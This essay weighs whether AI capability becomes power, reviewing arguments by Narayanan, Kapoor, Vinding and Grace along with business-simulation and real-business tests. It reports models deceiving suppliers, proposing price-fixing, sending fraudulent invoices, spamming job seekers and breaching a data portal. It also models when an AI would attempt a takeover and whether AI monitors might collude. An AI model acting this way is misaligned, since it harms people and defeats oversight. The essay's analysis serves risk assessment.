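*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case against treating intelligence as the source of power. They point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with people working unaided, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than the people using it.

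Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they doubt that this must make AI powerful. People who fear superintelligence often assume that a capable enough AI will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on limiting its power. Companies can give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit.

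They also expect people to adopt AI slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Much of what organisations know is in unwritten habits, so AI would have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

But technology comes from intelligence, and a chimpanzee given a library and a workshop would gain almost nothing from them. Comparing AI with people who use AI also makes it nearly impossible for AI to outperform them, because every improvement in the AI improves the pair. The pair is better than the AI alone only if the person contributes something. For some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a good player with a program could beat the program alone. By the mid-2010s, the player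 added little or nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as one of the few activities in which human slowness matters much. But speed evidently isn't the only human limit. Biologists had spent decades trying to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and they were still far behind in 2020 when the AI system AlphaFold predicted many of them about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. AlphaFold also supports the other half of their argument, though, since it gave biologists a great deal of power without gaining any itself.

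I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate capability from power, but wrong to set technology against intelligence, since human dominance needed both. Their more practical claim is that people can keep deciding what AI may do. That becomes doubtful if a manager approves plans that only the AI understands, because the manager has formal authority but can't use it well. They expect market forces to discourage such arrangements, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. But their analysis leaves out military AI, and armies may face more pressure than anyone else to hand over decisions quickly.

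### Can the step from ape to human happen again?

Vinding thinks people who compare future AI with humans among chimpanzees are treating a unique event as a pattern. Unlike chimpanzees, humans already have technology that improves over generations and a language in which to build up a science, so a cleverer agent can only improve on these. For example, astronomers already predict the movements of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could make the predictions slightly better, but that would be a far smaller step than going from no physics to some.

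A chimpanzee also can't grasp what human politics or science is about, whereas people can work out a good deal about minds much greater than their own. They can calculate how much computing a star's energy would support, or use economics and game theory to think about how such minds might compete. Vinding concludes that one AI is unlikely to leap suddenly beyond everyone else, but warns against complacency about other risks.

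This is a good objection to the idea that AI would be incomprehensible to us. It is less reassuring about AI's power, because an agent can dominate others without having any ability they lack completely. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro led a force of 168 men that captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Spaniards and Incas all had language, farming and technology that had improved over many generations. The Spaniards also had steel and horses, and disease and local allies contributed greatly to the conquest. The two peoples were equally intelligent, so the conquest isn't evidence about intelligence, but it does show that a difference of degree can do great harm.

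Vinding's own example from chess points the same way. Players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. A beginner has a rating of around 300, while Magnus Carlsen reached the human record of 2,882. One estimate puts perfect play at around 3,600. The distance from beginner to champion is thus more than three times the distance from champion to perfection, which Vinding takes as a sign that humans may already be near the top in some abilities. But with ratings *A* and *B*, the weaker player *A* should expect to score

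1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

of the available points. Against a perfect player, Carlsen would get about 1.6 points in a hundred games, and that includes half a point for every draw. A small improvement by the standards of the whole scale can be enough to win almost every contest.

AI may also go from none to some in an ability that humans have never had. Developers can pass a whole skill from one AI system to another by copying a file.

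### Is intelligence an overwhelming advantage?

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that intelligence is only one advantage among many, along with money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Among Americans, people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace knows of no reason to expect that a lead in intelligence would eventually outweigh a deficit in everything else.

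The elephants are a weak example, since they have little to gain from ruling gnats. Humans and mosquitoes are a better test because their interests conflict. People have driven malaria out of Europe and North America, but it still kills roughly 600,000 people a year, mostly where there is little money for nets, drugs and clinics. Greater intelligence has given humans a lot of power over mosquitoes, but not complete victory.

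An AI would also have handicaps that clever people don't. Grace expects AI systems to belong to companies, which would keep whatever the systems earned. With no wages, property or vote, an AI might do brilliant work for years without gaining any influence. Employers may also prefer a less capable system that they can trust.

Defenders of the argument for AI risk reply that this applies mainly to AI only slightly cleverer than people, and that companies will build cleverer systems because competition keeps making tasks harder. For example, if one political party uses AI to win elections, its opponents need a better AI to beat it. On this view, the tasks eventually become harder than taking power from humanity, and the systems that can do them become dangerous unless developers have learned to control them.

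But people's defences may improve during that time too. A soldier with a rifle could defeat many swordsmen but couldn't seize a modern country alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved as well. Even military coups need many soldiers to cooperate in secret, and they often fail because the plotters can't trust each other. People could similarly use some AI systems to monitor others. Whether this works depends on how quickly AI improves and whether the monitoring systems would side with the ones they monitor, which is more plausible if both are copies of the same model.

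Power could also pass to AI without anything like a coup. People might still own every company and win every vote, but find it harder each year to get what they want from an economy they no longer understand. Grace considers the risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no good case that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### One brilliant mind or many connected ones

If humans owe most of their power to knowledge built up over generations, it seems much less plausible that a single machine could outthink the world. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across an ocean. A machine with human-level intelligence but no access to society would be in Alice's position.

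Even with that access, an AI twice as clever as anyone else wouldn't have technology twice as good, because one individual adds almost nothing to what a society knows. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though von Neumann helped. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore be unlikely to invent decisive weapons alone and in secret.

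But the same explanation makes large numbers of connected AI systems more worrying. They can read much of what people have written, so they don't have to start where Alice did. Grace guesses that AI will absorb this knowledge and coordinate better than people do, and so may be even better placed to compete with humans than its individual intelligence suggests. Genewein and colleagues think the culture of superintelligent AI systems could eventually evolve much faster than ours. People have to put what they know into words, which others then have to interpret, whereas copies of one model can share their experiences directly.

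In Henrich's model of how populations gain and lose skills, a human population has to be large enough for rare improvements to make up for poor copying. Tasmanians may have lost their bone tools because their population was below this threshold. If copying is perfect, the threshold disappears because there are no losses to make up for, and skill improves at any population size as long as learners vary.

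In this model, though, if every copy of an AI makes the same attempts, a million copies discover no more than one copy would. They would also repeat each other's mistakes. Developers would have to give the copies different tasks or different training to benefit from having so many.

People also know things that are not written down. Amundsen learned to live in the Arctic directly from the Inuit, and a factory's machines contain knowledge that even its owner may not be able to explain. Watching others can also mislead. A student who sees a doctor withhold a drug may not know that the patient is allergic to it, and Genewein and colleagues mention a similar problem for AI that learns to make decisions from recordings. They also cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. After that, AI will increasingly have to learn from simulations, its own work and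 the physical world.

Humans might benefit from what AI systems discover. Grace expects AI to sell its intellectual work, much as people do, and so add to a shared stock of knowledge instead of building a private one. Chimpanzees, by contrast, get almost nothing from human science. But humans can share in AI's knowledge only if AI systems pass it on in a form people can use. People can learn from a kayak or a book by studying it, but AI models store their skills as billions of numbers, and even their developers understand little of what those numbers mean.

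### How easily could an AI take control?

Arguments that AI will seize power often assume that it could do so easily and in many ways. If so, even a slight preference for being in charge might be enough to make it try. But if taking control is difficult, an AI that wants more power also has to consider what it would lose by failing.

Suppose an AI values success at *S*, failure at *F* and its best peaceful alternative at *B*. It gains by making the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than

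(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If successfully seizing power is worth 100 to an AI, failing is worth 0 and cooperating peacefully is worth 90, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. Many animals face the same tradeoff and back away from fights they would probably win, since a wound could kill them.

An AI might have less to lose. If it expects a backup to survive, failure might be worth 80 instead of 0, and then a 50% chance of success is enough to make trying worthwhile. But a failed attempt could also lead people to delete every copy, which would make failure worse for an AI than for an animal that loses one fight. If success is almost certain, the AI gains by trying even when cooperation is worth 99.

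The number of routes matters because people would have to block all of them. Suppose each route independently has a 90% chance of being closed, either because security is good or because the AI has learned not to use it. The chance that at least one is open is then 10% with one route, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty. The 90% figure is invented, and real routes aren't independent, since one good security team may close many at once or one mistake may open many. But the example shows why a rule such as not lying to people could restrain an AI with few other options and hardly affect one with hundreds.

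Limiting what AI systems can reach therefore closes some routes to power and makes an attempt by any remaining route more likely to fail. It protects much less against an AI that people have willingly put in charge, since that AI wouldn't need to seize power.

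## Has more capable AI gained more control so far?

More capable AI models finish longer tasks and usually earn more in simulated businesses, but they have gained little control over the real world so far. In two tests in the second half of 2026, researchers gave leading models money and let them start real businesses, and none of the businesses made a profit. It is hard to say how much the models' limited control reflects their abilities, because people decide what AI systems may do and can take back whatever they grant.

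Exam scores measure an AI's capability, not its power, because passing an exam doesn't change the AI's surroundings. Better signs of power are finishing a long task without help, acquiring and keeping resources, and getting a result that people or other AI systems resist. The first two are kinds of "power to", and the third is "power over".

### Do AI test scores share a general factor?

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI as they do in animals, using models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) instead of, say, crows' scores on puzzles. They keep finding a strong one. It explains about half of the variation in scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026),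 which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for 96 model versions on twelve benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

General factors usually explain 30% to 60% of the variation in animals' performance on cognitive tests. The average correlation between animals' abilities was 0.185, whereas Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between AI benchmarks. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68.

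Part of the general factor's strength comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. Newer AI models likewise have more computing power and better training data, so they would beat older ones at nearly everything even if developers had to improve each skill separately. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%. With so few models, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points.

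Krakauer compared models of similar age on four benchmarks. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Newer models may be starting to specialise, though four models are too few to show it.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. One deep ability might govern performance on every task, so improving it would improve everything. Or developers might be improving many separate abilities together because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI leans slightly towards separate abilities. Anthropic's Claude models were better at operating computers, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall scores suggested, which matched what Anthropic was known to be working on.

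That weakness in mathematics has since gone. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest problems on a mathematics benchmark, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had solved fewer than 10%. The gain could come from an improvement in a deep ability or from Anthropic working harder on mathematics. This matters for power because only a deep ability would reliably help a model with problems it was never trained for.

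### Longer tasks

Several tests give models a large task to complete without help. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes MirrorCode, in which models write code for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long, from scratch. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026. Newer models also do better at long video games. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 18,000 steps to finish *Pokémon Red*, while its successor, GPT-5, needed about 6,500.

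Paid work is more demanding because a client has to accept the result. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the software around the models, which the testers upgraded at the same time.

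### A year of selling snacks

The longest-running comparison of AI in business comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by letting it run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles over prices by email, keeps the machine stocked and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money left at the end.

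| Developer | Model, from older to newer | Average final balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

OpenAI's results doubled over these models, while Anthropic's went up and down. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, released between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, both earned less than Opus 4.7. Each average comes from five or six runs, and most are uncertain by $1,000 or more, so the small difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 means little.

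Andon Labs calculates that the best balance has risen by about $822 a month. The trend line includes only models that set a record, so it leaves out newer models that did worse. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. No person appears to have earned that much in the simulation, so the estimate is a rough guide to what is possible.

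Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. It often left its vending machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did better when Andon Labs had it reason less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's limited working space, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost track of earlier events.

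Training may also explain the decline. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that Anthropic had reported removing a part of Opus 4.8's training meant to teach business skills. If that caused the decline, running a business depends partly on separate training and not only on general ability. Nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without that part.

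Fable 5 is the clearest example of high scores in one setting not carrying over to another. It beat GPT-5.5 at mathematics and completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it earned less than Opus 4.7 however much reasoning it did, and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 when the three competed directly.

General scores are a better guide to performance on more structured work. Zhu found that a model's average on other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its scores on four tests that imitate professional tasks, such as customer service and writing reports. These tests did not form a separate factor. Using several factors instead of one average improved the predictions slightly, but not with every statistical method. General ability seems to help with many kinds of set tasks, but less reliably with a year of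 decisions in which early mistakes affect later ones.

### Bargaining and competing

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several models sell from machines at the same location and can trade, undercut each other or make deals. Fable 5 tried hardest to control the others. In five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model that proposed fixing prices, and it once planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies. It also sent about six times as many emails to other models as Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 still finished last, so in this case its attempts to gain power failed.

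GPT-6 Sol did much better against its rivals. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it won three of four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. It had also earned the most when each model ran its business alone. None of the three formed a cartel, but all of them deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up a history of lower prices.

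A model's lies to a simulated supplier may be weak evidence of how it would treat a real one. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customer was part of a simulation. Simulated suppliers also can't sue, warn other traders or call the police, so deception may be more profitable in the simulation than in a real market.

### Real businesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Petersson says AI-run vending machines became workable about six months after the first attempts, so Andon Labs moved on to harder businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

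The café lost 6,000 (Petersson doesn't name the currency) over a few months under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which once agreed to a 99% discount because a customer asked for it. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which did better and was harder to fool. But GPT-5.5 took over after the publicity of the opening had passed, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two models. GPT-5.5 also concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal, reasoning that the café had no sales outside them.

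In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them spam. A third model, Muse, chose to do nothing for more than 40 hours. Running the models cost about $2,800 in fees, and the models spent about $360 on purchases.

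The other test began on 30 November 2026 and used newer models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen businesses, five for each of three models, and their results:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000 and could use a bank account, a debit card, online payments, email and extra AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Astra came first mainly because it spent the least, including only $65 per business on advertising. Claude had far more sales but lost more than twice as much money, so ranking the models by profit reflected caution more than skill.

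A new company seldom makes a profit in three days, and Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages, which many founders use to find their first customers. Neither test included human founders with the same money, time and rules, so we don't know how much better people would have done. The simulated vending machine is easier in one important way, because customers come to it whatever the model does, whereas a real new business has to find people who want its product and trust an unfamiliar website.

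### Large gains, small effects

AI has proved major mathematical results, but it still fails at much ordinary professional work. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it sets for its staff on any task drawn from its own work. This is a demanding test, since a model can be useful without being able to replace a researcher.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain such gaps by arguing that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that matters most in a profession. For example, sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to argue a case. Mathematics is an exception, because proofs are both important and easy to check.

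Even when AI does a task well, the rest of the job can limit its effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

One possible reason is that programmers also have to plan, test and agree on changes. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, a figure chosen for illustration. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes

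0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

times as long, and releases rise by 30%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. But the limit depends on AI speeding up just one part of the job, and it would rise if AI learned to do the planning and testing as well.

### Can AI beat trained people at forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions matter for the question of power because an AI that was far better than us at both could foresee what people would do and then change their minds.

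The prediction about forecasting held true in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, on a test called ForecastBench. The test used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. After an adjustment for difficulty, the superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

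But the gap was closing. If the trend at the time continued, AI would catch up around November 2026, though any date from December 2025 to January 2028 was plausible. A result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not pull clearly ahead, so AI could catch up without proving them wrong. Many ForecastBench questions are also about economic data or the weather, which are easier to predict from past figures than a coup or an election is.

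The prediction about persuasion looks shakier. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence their answers. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. Claude was still more persuasive, including when it argued for wrong answers, which reduced quiz takers' earnings. However, the human persuaders had no training, and a wrong answer cost little. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments with such low stakes, since people may guard their savings more carefully than a quiz bonus.

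More capable models aren't always much more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Larger models changed people's opinions more, but training for persuasion and better instructions generally made a bigger difference. Those methods also made the models less accurate. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether a model could get people to do something that would harm them.

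### How much does permission explain?

Because people decide how much access AI gets, it is difficult to infer a model's ability from how much it controls. Suppose two models may each spend $100 without a manager's approval. They have the same control over money, even if one could manage a fortune and the other could barely manage the $100. If most companies limit AI in this way, more capable models will appear to have no more power than less capable ones, even if they would have far more without the limit.

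The business tests reduce this problem by giving every model the same access, which removes an obstacle, as giving matches to Kanzi the bonobo did. The models had money, email and a way to take payments, yet they earned almost nothing. Lack of access can't fully explain this, though the short time and the ban on unsolicited messages may have contributed.

Some restrictions are in the models themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which probably closed off some ways of finding customers. Fable 5 would lie to suppliers but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Training a model to refuse certain actions is another way of withholding permission, and a model without that training might gain more. But the models in Bottleneck Labs' test showed less restraint and did not profit from it. Email providers blocked Qwen's messages,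 and Bottleneck Labs cancelled its invoices and disabled the accounts.

Permission can also make AI look more powerful than it is. People give more responsibility to models that have done well, as Andon Labs did when it moved from vending machines to a café and a shop. The AI managers there advertised jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired them. Greater capability brought these systems more control, but they got it because people trusted them with it, and people could take it away. For example, the Gemini model that managed the café's staff could not stop Andon Labs from replacing it.

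Agents have also gone beyond their permissions. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Withholding access therefore does not always keep agents out, although getting into a system temporarily is much easier than keeping control of it.

Researchers could separate the effects of ability and permission by varying both. They could give weaker and stronger models the same business to run, first with a small budget and close supervision, then with more money, more time and fewer required approvals. If permission is the main limit, looser rules should help the stronger models much more than the weaker ones. If every model still fails, the cause is more likely to be a lack of ability or the difficulty of the business. Having human managers run the business under the same rules would help tell those two apart.
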